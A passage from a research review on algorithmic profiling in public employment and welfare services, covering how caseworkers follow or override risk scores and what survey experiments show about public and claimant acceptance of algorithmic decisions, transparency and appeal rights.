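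Officials saw jobseekers' knowledge of the scoring as an obstacle and kept the scoring secret. Presumably they expected people to tailor their answers, as jobseekers could with Denmark's tool. Scott and colleagues report that jobseekers formally had to consent to profiling, but anyone who refused lost their unemployed status and, with it, public healthcare. Jobseekers also had no right to question or appeal the profile.

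Caseworkers could change a profile, but according to official statistics they kept the computer's result in 99.4% of cases. This figure doesn't show whether they trusted the tool, because they had other reasons to keep its result. They had little time for each client, and the software logged every change. Changing a profile meant extra work and possibly a conversation with a supervisor.

The override rate also leaves out any disagreement that came before the profile was calculated. A caseworker who thought a client belonged in another profile could word a question differently or enter a more convenient answer, and the resulting profile would count as accepted.

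To measure agreement, an agency has to record the caseworker's judgement before showing them the computer's result. Fribourg did this, and the two estimates often differed by months. If the Polish agency had asked caseworkers to choose a profile first, it could have compared their choices with the computer's and counted how many caseworkers accepted the computer's profile when it differed from their own.

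The eventual challenge came from outside the employment offices, when Poland's human rights commissioner took the system to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the tribunal ruled that parliament itself, not a minister, had to specify in law which data the agency could use for profiling. The government abolished profiling the following year. For five years, the statistics had shown almost perfect compliance, even though many people objected to the system and it lacked a proper legal basis.

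### What explanations do to a caseworker's judgement

Polish caseworkers received a profile with no explanation of how the computer had reached it. Researchers in Portugal have studied what happens when counsellors also get an explanation. Their 2018 paper, *Predicting, explaining, and understanding risk of long-term unemployment*, notes that agencies choose simple statistical models because people can interpret them, but finds that the caseworkers who use these models may not understand them. If so, the agency gives up accuracy without helping caseworkers understand the profile. The paper proposes a more complex model with post-hoc explanations.

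This is a problem for the case for interpretable models. A counsellor may not understand the coefficients of a logistic regression as a data scientist would. The curves of an explainable boosting machine may be easier to read, though jobseekers and counsellors in Slovenia struggled even with simple graphs. A model should count as interpretable only if the people who will use it can understand it, and an agency can find that out only by testing the model with them.

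In *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020) studied how Portuguese counsellors used a system that scored each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment and was meant to guide the help they assigned. They used several methods to examine how far counsellors remained attached to their decisions or became detached from them. A detached counsellor may follow a score without agreeing with it, as some apparently did in Poland. They concluded that realising the potential of data-driven decisions in a public agency is complicated.

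Members of the same group later ran a field experiment (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024). All the counsellors received risk predictions from a black-box XGBoost model, and the treatment group also saw how much each variable contributed to the prediction, measured by Shapley values. The explanations did not reliably help, and counsellors made worse decisions when an explanation included a variable that conflicted with what they already believed.

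Wan and colleagues think this happens because the conflicting variable takes up too much of the counsellor's attention. For example, a counsellor may be convinced that experienced tradespeople always find work. If the explanation for a 58-year-old electrician lists age first, the counsellor may spend the meeting thinking about whether age really matters for electricians, and overlook that this one hasn't worked for three years. Given only the score, they might have considered the whole file.

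The experiment tested explanations of a black box, so it doesn't show that interpretable models have the same effect. But switching to an interpretable model might not solve the problem, because an explainable boosting machine's chart of contributions could also distract the counsellor, even though the contributions would be accurate.

French evidence is more encouraging about attitudes, but it comes from only one adviser and one manager. *Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services* (Sirman-Winkler, Szafran and Wang, 2024), a draft review of qualitative research, quotes a former adviser in the French service who used to get "the raw score but without any explanation" and now gets information that helps to interpret it. A manager in the same service hoped that adding reasons would make it easier to win advisers' support. Counsellors in the same French study generally considered profiling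 useless.

The French agency made other changes at the same time. It stopped using the word "profiling" because the term caused so much tension. It also recruited new advisers on different contracts and gave them nine days of training, mostly on the IT systems. Older advisers with civil-servant status said they didn't need statistics to assess a client, while younger ones were more willing to use them. If use rose, better explanations may be part of the reason, but so may the hiring of advisers who had never done the job without statistical profiling.

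### The work that tools add

The French study is one of nine that Sirman-Winkler and colleagues found after screening almost 2,900 publications. The others come from Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Sirman-Winkler and colleagues conclude that algorithmic profiling adds to caseworkers' administrative burden, although agencies introduce it to save time.

This conclusion is plausible, but most of the evidence for it concerns software other than profiling tools. Only the French study is listed as covering a statistical profiling tool. The rest cover case-management systems, a data dashboard, the automation of routine tasks and workshops like the one in Berlin. In one Danish job centre, a caseworker kept a separate Word document on every client because the official system couldn't show several notes at once. That is a good reason to dislike the system, but it is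 unrelated to prediction. The eleven and a half minutes in Fribourg are better evidence because they came from a profiling questionnaire.

The review also reports that some work coaches in Rotterdam registered clients incorrectly because they didn't know exactly what the terms on their dashboard meant. Even a readable model trained on those records would learn the mistakes.

Sirman-Winkler and colleagues found that tools can both narrow and widen a caseworker's discretion. A Danish caseworker spoke of "artistic freedom" in applying the official categories. In France, some advisers ignored the tools and entered the data afterwards, some used them to check their own diagnosis, and others left most of the diagnosis to the tools, though all three groups would appear as users in the agency's statistics.

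### When caseworkers know better, and when the screen takes over

Overruling a model can improve a decision if the caseworker knows something that isn't in the data. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, compared three ways of choosing who gets counselling in Flanders: by algorithm, by counsellors, and by letting jobseekers put themselves forward. The agency had used the algorithm for only a small fraction of people, and counsellors often appeared to have valuable information that the algorithm lacked. This fits the finding by van den Berg and colleagues that caseworkers' predictions in Germany add a little to a model's.

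An agency that pushes its staff to follow the score would lose some of their knowledge about clients. Not every override is resistance, since a counsellor who ignores a high risk score because she knows the client has a job offer is using the tool sensibly.

The opposite problem is that a tool can change what caseworkers consider worth knowing. To make decisions fairer and more efficient, the Flemish agency, VDAB, gave its counsellors a dashboard that displays jobseekers' efforts to find work. Zwaenepoel and Zanoni (2025), in *Changing the Activation of At-Risk Jobseekers*, interviewed people about it, attended management meetings and analysed documents. They found that counsellors' attention had shifted to particular data points. Differences such as class and race became harder to see, and poor computer skills became the new sign of vulnerability. Those skills determined what support jobseekers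 got and how likely counsellors thought they were to find work.

A dashboard that tracks online activity can't easily distinguish a jobseeker who isn't looking from one who is asking for work at building sites. The Flemish profiling model has a similar weakness, because it uses clicks as a sign of motivation. It is still reasonable to worry about jobseekers who can't use a computer, since many vacancies are only online. Zwaenepoel and Zanoni did not compare counsellors with and without the dashboard, so they can't establish how much difference it made on its own. Still, their findings suggest that a display can narrow counsellors' judgement even when it is easy to read and widely used.

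### Understanding, the power to overrule, or workload?

The formal power to overrule a profiling tool does little to explain whether caseworkers follow it. Swiss caseworkers in 2005 and Polish caseworkers both had this power, but the Swiss chose the computer's top option no more often than colleagues who couldn't see it, while the Poles kept the computer's answer almost every time. Laboratory experiments suggest that people use a forecast more willingly if they can adjust it, but caseworkers may have little ability to adjust a score in practice, even when the rules allow it.

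Effort explains the contrast better. The easiest course was to leave the software closed in Switzerland and to leave the profile unchanged in Poland, and caseworkers in both countries did so for most of their clients. In Fribourg, caseworkers had to fill in the form before they could see any output, and they complained mainly about the time this took and the quality of the output. The comparison is rough, because the countries and tools differed in many other ways. But it suggests that an agency can produce high or low compliance by deciding which choice needs an extra step, without changing anyone's opinion of the tool.

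Workload doesn't explain everything, though. Even the Swiss caseworkers who took the time to open the estimates didn't follow them. Their own judgement and aims for the client seem to have mattered more. A shorter form would not have persuaded a caseworker who thought the software was designed for the wrong goal.

Understanding has the weakest support of the three. The 2005 software presented its advice simply, as months of work in green and red, but caseworkers ignored it. Explanations in Portugal made some decisions worse. The best evidence in favour is the French adviser's comment and the Fribourg caseworkers who misjudged the model because they didn't know what it included. None of these trials compared an interpretable model with a black box, so a modest benefit is still possible. For now, Räz's suggestion that interpretable models may lower caseworkers' resistance has less support than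 either asking caseworkers for less data or agreeing with them beforehand on what the tool is supposed to achieve.

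## How willing are the public and benefit claimants to accept algorithmic assessment?

Jobseekers and claimants can't avoid a profiling tool by not opening it, as many Swiss caseworkers did. They usually learn about the tool through an appointment, a letter or a refusal, if they learn about it at all. Most evidence on what they and the wider public think of these tools therefore comes from surveys, whose results seem to contradict each other. In one survey, a majority accepted most of the reasons for using algorithms in government, while in another, 70% of the people who read about an algorithm that wrongly blocked a benefit claim thought the process was unfair.

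### Accepting the reasons but not the tool

*Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024) reports a favourable result from almost 17,000 people in 16 OECD countries, with Canadians surveyed in 2019 and Europeans in spring 2020. The researchers told respondents that an algorithm could replace a human decision-maker, for example in selecting tax returns for audit, and listed eight reasons why a government might want this. 55.6% of respondents found at least five of the reasons acceptable.

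Of the respondents, 19% accepted every reason and 19% accepted none. The share who accepted at least five ranged from 44.3% in France to 67.2% in Italy, but country explained only about 2% of the differences between respondents. Personal characteristics mattered more. People on low incomes, who are more likely to need benefits, accepted on average about two-thirds of a reason fewer than otherwise similar people.

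The 55.6% reflects respondents' views of the government's reasons, so it is not an approval rating. Reducing fraud was one of those reasons, and 64% accepted it, but somebody can want less fraud and still object to a fraud model scoring their own claim. The introduction to the questions also didn't mention errors or any other drawback. On the other hand, Sidhu and colleagues counted "not sure" as not accepting, so some of the other 44.4% were undecided rather than opposed. Reducing decision time was the only reason without majority support, at 47%, although speed is one of the main benefits agencies expect from automation.

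People were less positive about a description of an employment tool. *Automation scenarios* (Kaun, Larsson and Masso, 2024) surveyed about 4,500 people in Estonia, Germany and Sweden in autumn 2021. In one scenario, a civil servant currently places jobseekers in training programmes after a single meeting that includes a 20-item questionnaire. The employment service is considering having jobseekers fill in a survey at home instead and sorting them automatically by score, "without them ever meeting a civil servant". Respondents rated three statements about each of three scenarios, including this one, from 1 (completely disagree) to 4 (completely agree). A higher average means a more positive attitude, and 2.5 is the midpoint.

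| Scenario | Accuracy stated | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting jobseekers into training | None | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| Predicting harm to children | 75% | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Predictive policing with facial recognition | 50% | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 |

The averages for the employment scenario are just below the midpoint of the scale in all three countries. The differences between countries are statistically significant but small. Estonia has the lowest average, even though its employment service now profiles people entirely digitally.

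Sorting jobseekers was the least popular use in every country. This is surprising because the employment scenario doesn't mention any errors, while in the policing scenario half the predictions are wrong, and the police arrest an innocent man and question him for hours. People may like the employment scenario less because it takes away a meeting with a person, whereas in the child welfare scenario a high score leads social workers to interview the family. They may also tolerate more when the aim is to protect a child or prevent a crime. The comparison is rough because the three statements differed between scenarios.

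In Estonia and Germany, respondents who trusted public institutions more were more sceptical of the employment scenario. Kaun and colleagues don't explain this, but people who trust civil servants may see less reason to replace them. If so, an agency can't rely on its good reputation to make an algorithm acceptable. More educated people were also more sceptical of this scenario, but in the 16-country survey they accepted more of the reasons. An agency that relied on only one of these findings could misjudge who opposes profiling.

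### The same decision by a person or a machine

The 70% figure comes from an experiment by RAND, an American research organisation. Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, gave 5,000 Americans two short stories. In the first, a well-qualified applicant has a video interview and doesn't get the job. In the second, an agency wrongly flags an eligible unemployed person's benefit application as potentially fraudulent and denies it. For each story, respondents were randomly assigned to one of two nearly identical versions, in which either an algorithm or a human had made the assessment.

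| Share of respondents who thought that | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| the hiring process was unfair | 23.4% | 65.3% |
| the hiring process may miss the best candidates | 59.8% | 79.8% |
| the benefit process was unfair | 41.5% | 70.0% |
| the benefit process may make too many wrong decisions | 56.1% | 72.4% |

The claimant suffers the same injustice in both versions of the benefit story, but most respondents called the process unfair only when an algorithm was responsible. They seem to have treated the human's mistake as an isolated lapse and the algorithm's as evidence of a faulty system. This isn't unreasonable, since a faulty algorithm repeats its mistake in every similar case. Respondents were also somewhat more likely to think the algorithm lacked transparency, but they considered the algorithm and the human about equally biased.

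Part of the gap in the benefit story comes from the order of the questions, because everyone read the hiring story first. Among those whose hiring story involved an algorithm, 74% thought the benefit algorithm was unfair, compared with 65% of those whose hiring story involved a human. The 65% figure is a fairer measure of opinion about the algorithm, but it is still about 25 points higher than the figure for a human official. The order effect suggests that people judge an algorithm more harshly after hearing about a bad decision by another one.

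Other experiments have found the opposite. *For Me or Against Me?*, a series of six experiments about decisions in organisations, found that people thought AI was fairer than a human when the decision went against them, because they saw AI as unemotional. The advantage shrank when the researchers pointed out that AI can be biased. The two findings may be compatible, because whether people prefer a machine may depend on whether they expect malice or mistakes. A person who narrowly misses a promotion may be relieved that nobody's personal dislike was involved, but impartiality does not reassure a claimant whom the agency has wrongly suspected of fraud.

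Both experiments compare a machine with a person, but most profiling tools produce a score for a caseworker to use. In *Humans versus machines*, Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) tested this arrangement in Germany. In July 2021, almost 4,000 people judged short descriptions of decisions in banking, personnel management, criminal justice and employment agencies. In the employment descriptions, the agency decided who would get a support measure or whose benefits to cut short. An algorithm either made the decision alone, recommended one to an employee, or only supplied information.

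Across the four settings, people thought an algorithmic recommendation with a human final decision was as fair as a mainly human decision, and fairer than an algorithm acting alone. Surveys about full automation therefore probably overstate opposition to profiling as most agencies practise it. But respondents presumably imagined an employee who thinks about the recommendation, whereas Polish caseworkers could overrule the algorithm but hardly ever did. People might view profiling less favourably if a survey described that practice accurately.

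### How many mistakes are acceptable?

People want far fewer errors than any current profiling model can achieve. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. Respondents imagined, for example, 100 people who are suitable for a job, then estimated how many a computer program would wrongly assess as unsuitable and gave the maximum number of such errors they would accept. They answered similar questions about the opposite error, and about creditworthiness, reoffending and healthy behaviour.

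On average, people expected about 20 to 30 mistakes per 100 and were willing to accept 5 to 7. The study didn't cover the profiling of jobseekers, but the Swiss model described earlier gives an idea of the gap between the errors people accept and those that profiling makes. At the threshold Räz chose, the model missed 20 of every 100 people who became long-term unemployed and wrongly flagged about 41 of every 100 who did not. Using a black box instead of an interpretable model would barely narrow this gap.

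Taken literally, these limits would also rule out caseworkers, whose predictions were wrong about 40% of the time in the German study by van den Berg and colleagues. Half the respondents answered about human experts, and their limits were not consistently different, although for job applicants they were slightly stricter with the algorithm. An agency has to use some method, but respondents didn't have to say what they would do if no method could meet their limit. The 5 to 7 is therefore better read as a sign of how seriously people take such mistakes.

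Acceptance also depended on the type of mistake. People who had been unemployed at some time in the previous ten years were more willing to let an algorithm pass unsuitable applicants, a mistake that might get them a job. A survey question about "errors" in general can't detect this.

Most respondents also overrated existing tools. For example, 61% overestimated the accuracy of COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. An agency that publishes its tool's real error rates may therefore lose the support of some people who had assumed it was more accurate.

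### What claimants would give up for a faster decision

Most of these surveys don't separate people who depend on benefits from those who don't. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) separates them in three studies with 3,249 people. The studies asked about a trade-off agencies may face, in which an AI program decides claims faster but wrongly rejects more people who are entitled to a benefit.

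In the first study, public servants would take eight weeks to process an application. The AI program was one to six weeks faster, but made 5% to 30% more false rejections. Participants rated all 36 combinations of speed and error rate from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). The second study used the same method for Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, with a normal wait of four weeks. The third was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary, so researchers can work out how much each feature matters. Participants chose between two AI programs 30 times.

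| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| Choice | Public servant or AI | Public servant or AI | One of two AI programs |
| Extra false rejections tolerated | 2.4 points per week saved | 5 points per week saved | 0.2 points per 1% of the wait saved |
| Claimants' willingness to use AI, compared with non-claimants | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower | Not measured |

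The figure of 2.4 means that saving one week raised the average rating as much as 2.4 extra percentage points of false rejections lowered it. British participants tolerated twice as many errors for each week saved, but a week was a quarter of their normal wait, compared with an eighth in the American study. When the time saved is measured as a share of the normal wait, all three studies give about the same rate, roughly 0.2 percentage points of extra errors for each 1% of time saved. Dong and colleagues had wrongly predicted that British participants would tolerate less than 5 points of extra errors to save a week.

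In the British study, people slightly preferred public servants to an AI that was exactly as fast and as accurate, giving it an average rating of 45.4. By the exchange rate, an AI that saved a week but made 5 points more false rejections would get about the same rating. People would still prefer the public servant, so the exchange rate doesn't show that they would accept such a program.

Participants may also have understood the error figures differently. "5% more false rejections" could mean five more for every 100 eligible applicants, or 5% more than the current number. If public servants wrongly reject 30% of eligible applicants, as the third study assumed, the rate would rise to 35% under the first reading and 31.5% under the second. The published exchange rates use percentage points, so if many participants assumed the second meaning, they accepted fewer errors than those rates suggest.

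Claimants were on average less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, whatever the combination of speed and errors, but the difference of almost six points is modest. In the British study, individual ratings of the equally good AI had a standard deviation of 28.7, about five times the gap. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen claimant would be more sceptical than a randomly chosen non-claimant only about 56% of the time. Many claimants were therefore more open to AI than the average non-claimant.

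All three studies recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and participants could see from the title that the subject was AI in social welfare. Claimants who struggle with computers, or who fear their answers might reach the agency, are unlikely to have taken part, so the real gap could be larger.

The third study suggests that claimants may be less willing partly because they care less about speed, the main advantage that agencies offer them. Speed counted about half as much for claimants as for non-claimants. Halving the waiting time made claimants 11 percentage points more likely to choose a program, compared with 19 points for non-claimants. Claimants weren't unusually worried about wrongful rejections, and gave errors only 9% less weight than non-claimants did. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants care about other things that non-claimants don't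 recognise, but the experiment varied only speed and errors, so it couldn't identify them. It also couldn't measure dislike of AI itself, because both options were AI programs.

Disadvantaged people are not always more averse to algorithmic assessment. In the RAND experiment, the gap between judgements of the algorithm and of the human was larger among white respondents than among ethnic minorities. People whom officials have treated unfairly may see less reason to prefer officials to an algorithm.

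### Imagining what claimants want

In the first two studies, about half the participants answered as a member of the other group. Non-claimants imagined they were applying for a benefit, and claimants imagined they were taxpayers judging someone else's application. Dong and colleagues then compared these guesses with the other group's own answers.

Non-claimants overestimated how favourably claimants view AI, by 6.4 points in the American study and 4.2 in the British one. Their guesses stayed close to their own opinions. American non-claimants were 5.9 points more favourable to AI than claimants, so their average guess almost matched their own average rating. In Britain, the real difference was 5.7 points, and non-claimants allowed for only about 1.5. The British participants had a financial incentive to guess accurately, earning an extra three pence for every answer within five points of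 the truth, up to 60 pence on top of a £1.60 fee.

British claimants' guesses about non-claimants were much better, on average less than a point too low. American claimants' guesses were 4.8 points too low, which means they also mostly projected their own view onto the other group. Only 95 American claimants made such guesses, and nobody paid them for guessing accurately. In the third study, claimants correctly judged how much speed mattered to non-claimants but underestimated how much accuracy did. The conclusion that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them therefore depends largely on the British study. The evidence that non-claimants misjudge claimants is stronger, since they did so in all three studies.

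When non-claimants imagined that the application was their own, their ratings hardly changed, so the experience of claiming seems to matter more than the wording of the question. These guesses also help to answer the objection that the main result might reflect whose money was involved, since claimants who answered for themselves were judging their own application and non-claimants were judging a stranger's.

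The British study found no credible evidence that non-claimants were better at guessing claimants' views if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew current claimants or expected to claim soon. This is a good argument for asking claimants directly instead of relying on officials who know claimants or once claimed a benefit themselves, and Dong and colleagues recommend involving claimants in design. These studies don't show that involvement would make claimants more willing to accept AI, because nobody in them took part in designing anything.

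### Telling people that they can appeal

The British study tested one simple form of participation in use. Half the participants were told that claimants could appeal to public servants if they were unhappy with the AI's decision. They believed this more than the other half did, but their preference between AI and public servants differed only slightly, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The Max Planck Society's press summary, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), says that the information slightly increased trust, but the paper reports only this difference in preferences.

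In the laboratory experiments on procedural fairness, even an unused opportunity to speak could make a procedure seem fairer. But an appeal comes after the harm is done. A claimant wrongly rejected by the program has to notice the mistake, write to the agency and wait again, which may use up all the time the program saved. Claimants may reasonably prefer a decision that is correct the first time.

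The participants only read that an appeal was possible. People who had appealed successfully, or who had seen the agency change its rules afterwards, might feel differently about the tool. Still, this study gives agencies no reason to expect that a line about appeal rights in their letters will win claimants over.

### Opinions and behaviour

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes a field experiment that tested whether people's experience of algorithms shapes their policy views. If it does, agencies could hope that opposition would fade as more people used well-functioning tools. In February 2023, researchers hired American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked how much they supported using algorithms for decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps.

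The workers then learned which of two tasks they would get, one paying three dollars and the other one dollar. Some read that an algorithm had assessed their suitability, and others that a member of staff had. In fact the assignment was random, and everyone did the same work, rating comments by experts. Depending on the group, the comments were optimistic about AI, pessimistic about AI, or about fashion. Several days later, about 1,500 workers answered the policy questions again in a survey from an apparently unrelated employer.

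Working under an algorithm made no measurable difference to workers' policy views, whether or not it had given them the better-paid task. But workers whom the algorithm had assigned were less satisfied and put less effort into the task. One complained that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally". Reading comments about AI did change workers' opinions, even among those who had started out with the other view, but it didn't change how they worked. Those who read about AI's benefits were 12 percentage points more likely to support using algorithms to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while those who read about its risks were 8 points less likely to.

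Only two dollars were at stake, so being refused a benefit might affect policy views more. But if the result holds for employment services, jobseekers who dislike their computer-generated profile could give careless answers or put less effort into the agency's programmes without reporting any more opposition to profiling in a survey. The Fribourg caseworkers' complaints also predicted their behaviour poorly.

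The experiment also suggests that many opinions about government algorithms are not very firm. When the workers first answered, only 15% were familiar with ChatGPT, which had just come out. The 16-country survey and the survey in Estonia, Germany and Sweden took place before ChatGPT's release, so their percentages may be out of date. Comparisons within a survey, such as the lower rating for sorting jobseekers, have probably changed less than the percentages.

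Opinions seem firmer when the consequences are serious. The comments about AI had little effect on views about parole and other decisions that punish individuals. According to a Columbia University profile of Shir Raviv, who studies public opinion on AI, Americans strongly oppose using AI to punish people or to draw conclusions about individuals instead of groups. Both objections apply to a fraud model if its flags lead to sanctions, but only the second applies to a model used to offer early counselling.

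Surveys show which features people dislike and who dislikes them most, and they can help a government anticipate political opposition. They are much worse at predicting what individuals will do. The RAND respondents were slightly more willing to take legal action against an algorithm's decision than against a human's, but the question was hypothetical, and a real lawsuit takes time and money. The claimants in the British study could express a preference for a public servant, but in practice claimants rarely get that choice, and most need the money and will apply anyway.

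Dong and colleagues worry that a badly balanced system could discourage some eligible people from claiming, for fear of being wrongly accused of fraud. In the British study, the combinations of speed and errors that participants disliked most were also those that they said would lower their trust in the government. But the researchers did not observe whether participants later claimed a benefit, appealed or avoided the agency. An agency could test this by introducing a tool in some randomly chosen offices first and comparing how many people in each office complete their applications, keep their appointments and contest decisions.

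## Does the public approve more when a tool is transparent or affected people were consulted?

An agency that expects opposition can publish its model, consult a few claimants in a workshop, and tell everybody else that it did so. When researchers ask people directly, most seem to want both transparency and involvement. In *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), from the area around Pittsburgh, 73% of respondents were concerned that people know too little about how public algorithms work, and 65% that the public would have too little part in creating them. But only 8% reported being aware that public bodies used such algorithms, and it is easy to agree with a concern that a survey lists. A better test is whether people still choose transparency and consultation when they have to give up something else.

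### Choosing between burglary predictors

Pascal König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022) tested this most directly in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, the German study that applied three kinds of legitimacy to algorithms. They ran two conjoint experiments with more than 3,000 people from an online panel that mirrors the German population.

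In the first experiment, respondents read that an algorithm would help the police predict burglaries in their municipality. They then made ten choices, each between two versions of the algorithm and no algorithm. The versions differed in four ways.

| Feature | Possible levels |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder involvement | None; stakeholders give their opinion; stakeholders give their consent |
| Transparency | Only the software company knows how it works; the police also know in general terms; independent experts test it thoroughly |
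| Burglaries predicted, out of 100 | 5, 10 or 15 |
| Yearly cost per household | €6, €12 or €18 |

The second experiment repeated this and added an algorithm that predicts skin cancer. Half the respondents in each setting now saw detection rates of 85%, 90% or 95%, which are realistic for skin cancer but far too high for burglary.

Both involvement and transparency made people more likely to choose a version, transparency somewhat more so. There was no visible difference between letting people give an opinion and requiring their consent, although the first is consultation and the second comes close to a veto, which puts them far apart on Arnstein's ladder. Respondents also valued a general understanding within the police about as much as thorough testing by outside experts.

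The detection rate influenced approval much more than transparency or consultation did. Respondents already preferred a version that predicted 10 burglaries in 100 and cost €6 to having no algorithm, even if nobody had been consulted and only the software company knew how it worked.

### What transparency was worth

The first experiment's results imply that people would choose an algorithm the police understood about twice as often as an otherwise identical one that only the company understood. Conjoint researchers estimate how much each feature adds to an option's appeal, or utility. If one option's utility is higher than another's by *d*, people choose it e^*d* times as often. Each extra burglary predicted per 100 added about 0.15 to an algorithm's utility. Letting the police understand the algorithm added as much as 4.5 extra burglaries, or 0.15 × 4.5 ≈ 0.68, and e^0.68 is about 2.

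The same arithmetic gives the split when the more transparent algorithm predicts fewer burglaries.

| Predicted by the opaque algorithm | Predicted by the one the police understand | Share choosing the one the police understand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 10 in 100 | 66% |
| 10 in 100 | 5 in 100 | 48% |
| 15 in 100 | 5 in 100 | 30% |

(The shares follow from the rounded published figures. They assume that cost and involvement are equal, and leave out people who choose neither.)

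Pascal König and colleagues conclude that people will give up transparency for small gains in effectiveness, so the public is unlikely to demand accountable algorithms. They see this as a reason for binding rules on transparency. But 4.5 points is a substantial gain in this setting, since it would take the weakest algorithm from 5 burglaries to 9.5, nearly doubling its success. At the higher detection rates in the second experiment, people valued transparency even more, at over 6 points.

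The experiments also understated the drawbacks of a higher detection rate, which the Swiss example called recall. In that example, raising it by 4.5 points would mean finding nine more of the 200 people per 1,000 who became long-term unemployed. The agency could do this by lowering its threshold, but it would also flag more people wrongly. The researchers left out figures for these false alarms to keep the task simple, so the German respondents chose higher detection without having to accept more mistakes.

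It is also unclear how much people care about detection rates without a comparison. People shown rates of 5% to 15% were no more inclined to reject the algorithms than those shown 85% to 95%. Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters*, analysed a German survey of the same size on the same two uses, apparently with the same respondents. Acceptance depended much more on whether people trusted the organisation and thought the problem important than on how well the algorithm performed. The detection rate seems to matter most when people see two rates side by side, but a jobseeker encounters only one profiling tool.

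American evidence on policing is similar. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (2023), Schiff, Schiff and colleagues found that 4,200 adults were far more favourable to AI used by a local sheriff than by the FBI. Whether the agency had the resources and expertise to use the AI properly made no difference to their views, although it would presumably affect the AI's results.

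The main limitation for profiling is the choice of settings. Nearly everyone benefits when the police anticipate a burglary or a doctor catches a cancer early, but a welfare claimant whom a tool flags may get a visit from an inspector. None of the German respondents had to weigh transparency against a higher chance that the welfare agency would investigate them.

### Permits, appeals and human involvement

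A British experiment allows a rough check on the German exchange rate. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 people in December 2019. Respondents compared five pairs of systems for processing work visas and five pairs for residents' parking permits. For the parking permits, half were told that officials had little discretion because the rules depended on location, and half that officials had a lot because they judged need and caring responsibilities. Every system used an algorithm and respondents had to choose one from each pair, so the experiment shows which systems they prefer but not whether they want any of them.

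The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the chance that people chose a system.

| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Applicants can appeal | +9 | +11 | +12 |
| Details of the algorithm are available on request | +3 | +5 | +3 |
| Official makes 75% of the decision, not 0% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

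For visas, a 19-point increase in accuracy raised the chance by 18 points, almost one for one, so transparency was worth about 3 points of accuracy. The same calculation gives about 6 and 5 points for the two parking schemes. Accuracy and detection rate are different measures, and transparency meant different things in the two countries. Even so, both sets of experiments suggest that briefly mentioning transparency has a real but modest value, equal to about 3 to 6 points of performance.

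The right to appeal had two to four times the effect of transparency. In the parking scheme with much discretion, its effect was slightly larger than that of the whole improvement in accuracy. When respondents rated how fair each system was, an appeal mattered about as much as accuracy in both parking schemes. This seems to conflict with the British study of benefit claims, in which mentioning appeals hardly changed preferences. But people in that study who read nothing about appeals could assume that a right of appeal existed, whereas Horvath and colleagues' respondents were told that some systems had none. If this explains the difference, an agency would gain little approval by advertising a right of appeal that people already expect, but could lose a good deal by abolishing it.

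Human involvement had less effect than its prominence in policy debates would suggest. Horvath and colleagues had expected people to forgive an algorithm's faults if an official took a larger part in the decision, but found little sign of this. In the scheme with much discretion, which of the three is most like a caseworker judging a client's needs, only 25% human involvement did better than none, and the evidence for that was weak. Some respondents may have trusted officials less when those officials had more freedom to favour one applicant over another.

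### Publishing the model or explaining the decision

An appeal is participation in use, because applicants use it in their own cases. People in the United States also seem to value this kind of participation most. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) asked 1,213 American adults to each rate the acceptability, fairness and efficiency of five proposals for using an algorithm in a government programme. The proposals varied at random in nine ways.

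Respondents preferred tools that gave the affected person more agency by disclosing the use of an algorithm, explaining the decision, offering a chance to be heard and keeping a human in the process. Haim and Yogev had also expected stakeholder engagement to help, but they don't identify it as one of the components key to public support. It may still have had a small effect. The policy area mattered most for whether people found a proposal acceptable and fair, while accuracy mattered most only for whether they thought it efficient. This makes it risky to apply the German results to welfare, and suggests that accuracy may not matter most when the question is about fairness.

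Transparency can also benefit either the general public or the person affected. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, separated accessibility (outsiders can inspect the algorithm) from explainability (the person learns the reasons for a decision), using two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision had a stronger effect on trust than making the algorithm accessible. Some of the gain in trust extended to the official who made the decision, but the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios.

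*A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in China. Explanations again raised trust, but this time accessibility mattered too, and the effects were larger where officials had more discretion. The advantage of explanation over accessibility may therefore depend on the country.

Transparency probably increases approval modestly. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, added a non-technical explanation to neutral descriptions of six systems, including some in employment and public services. The explanation made people in France, Germany and Italy slightly more willing to let the systems make decisions, mainly by improving their general attitude and less by changing their beliefs about the systems. They remained worried about privacy.

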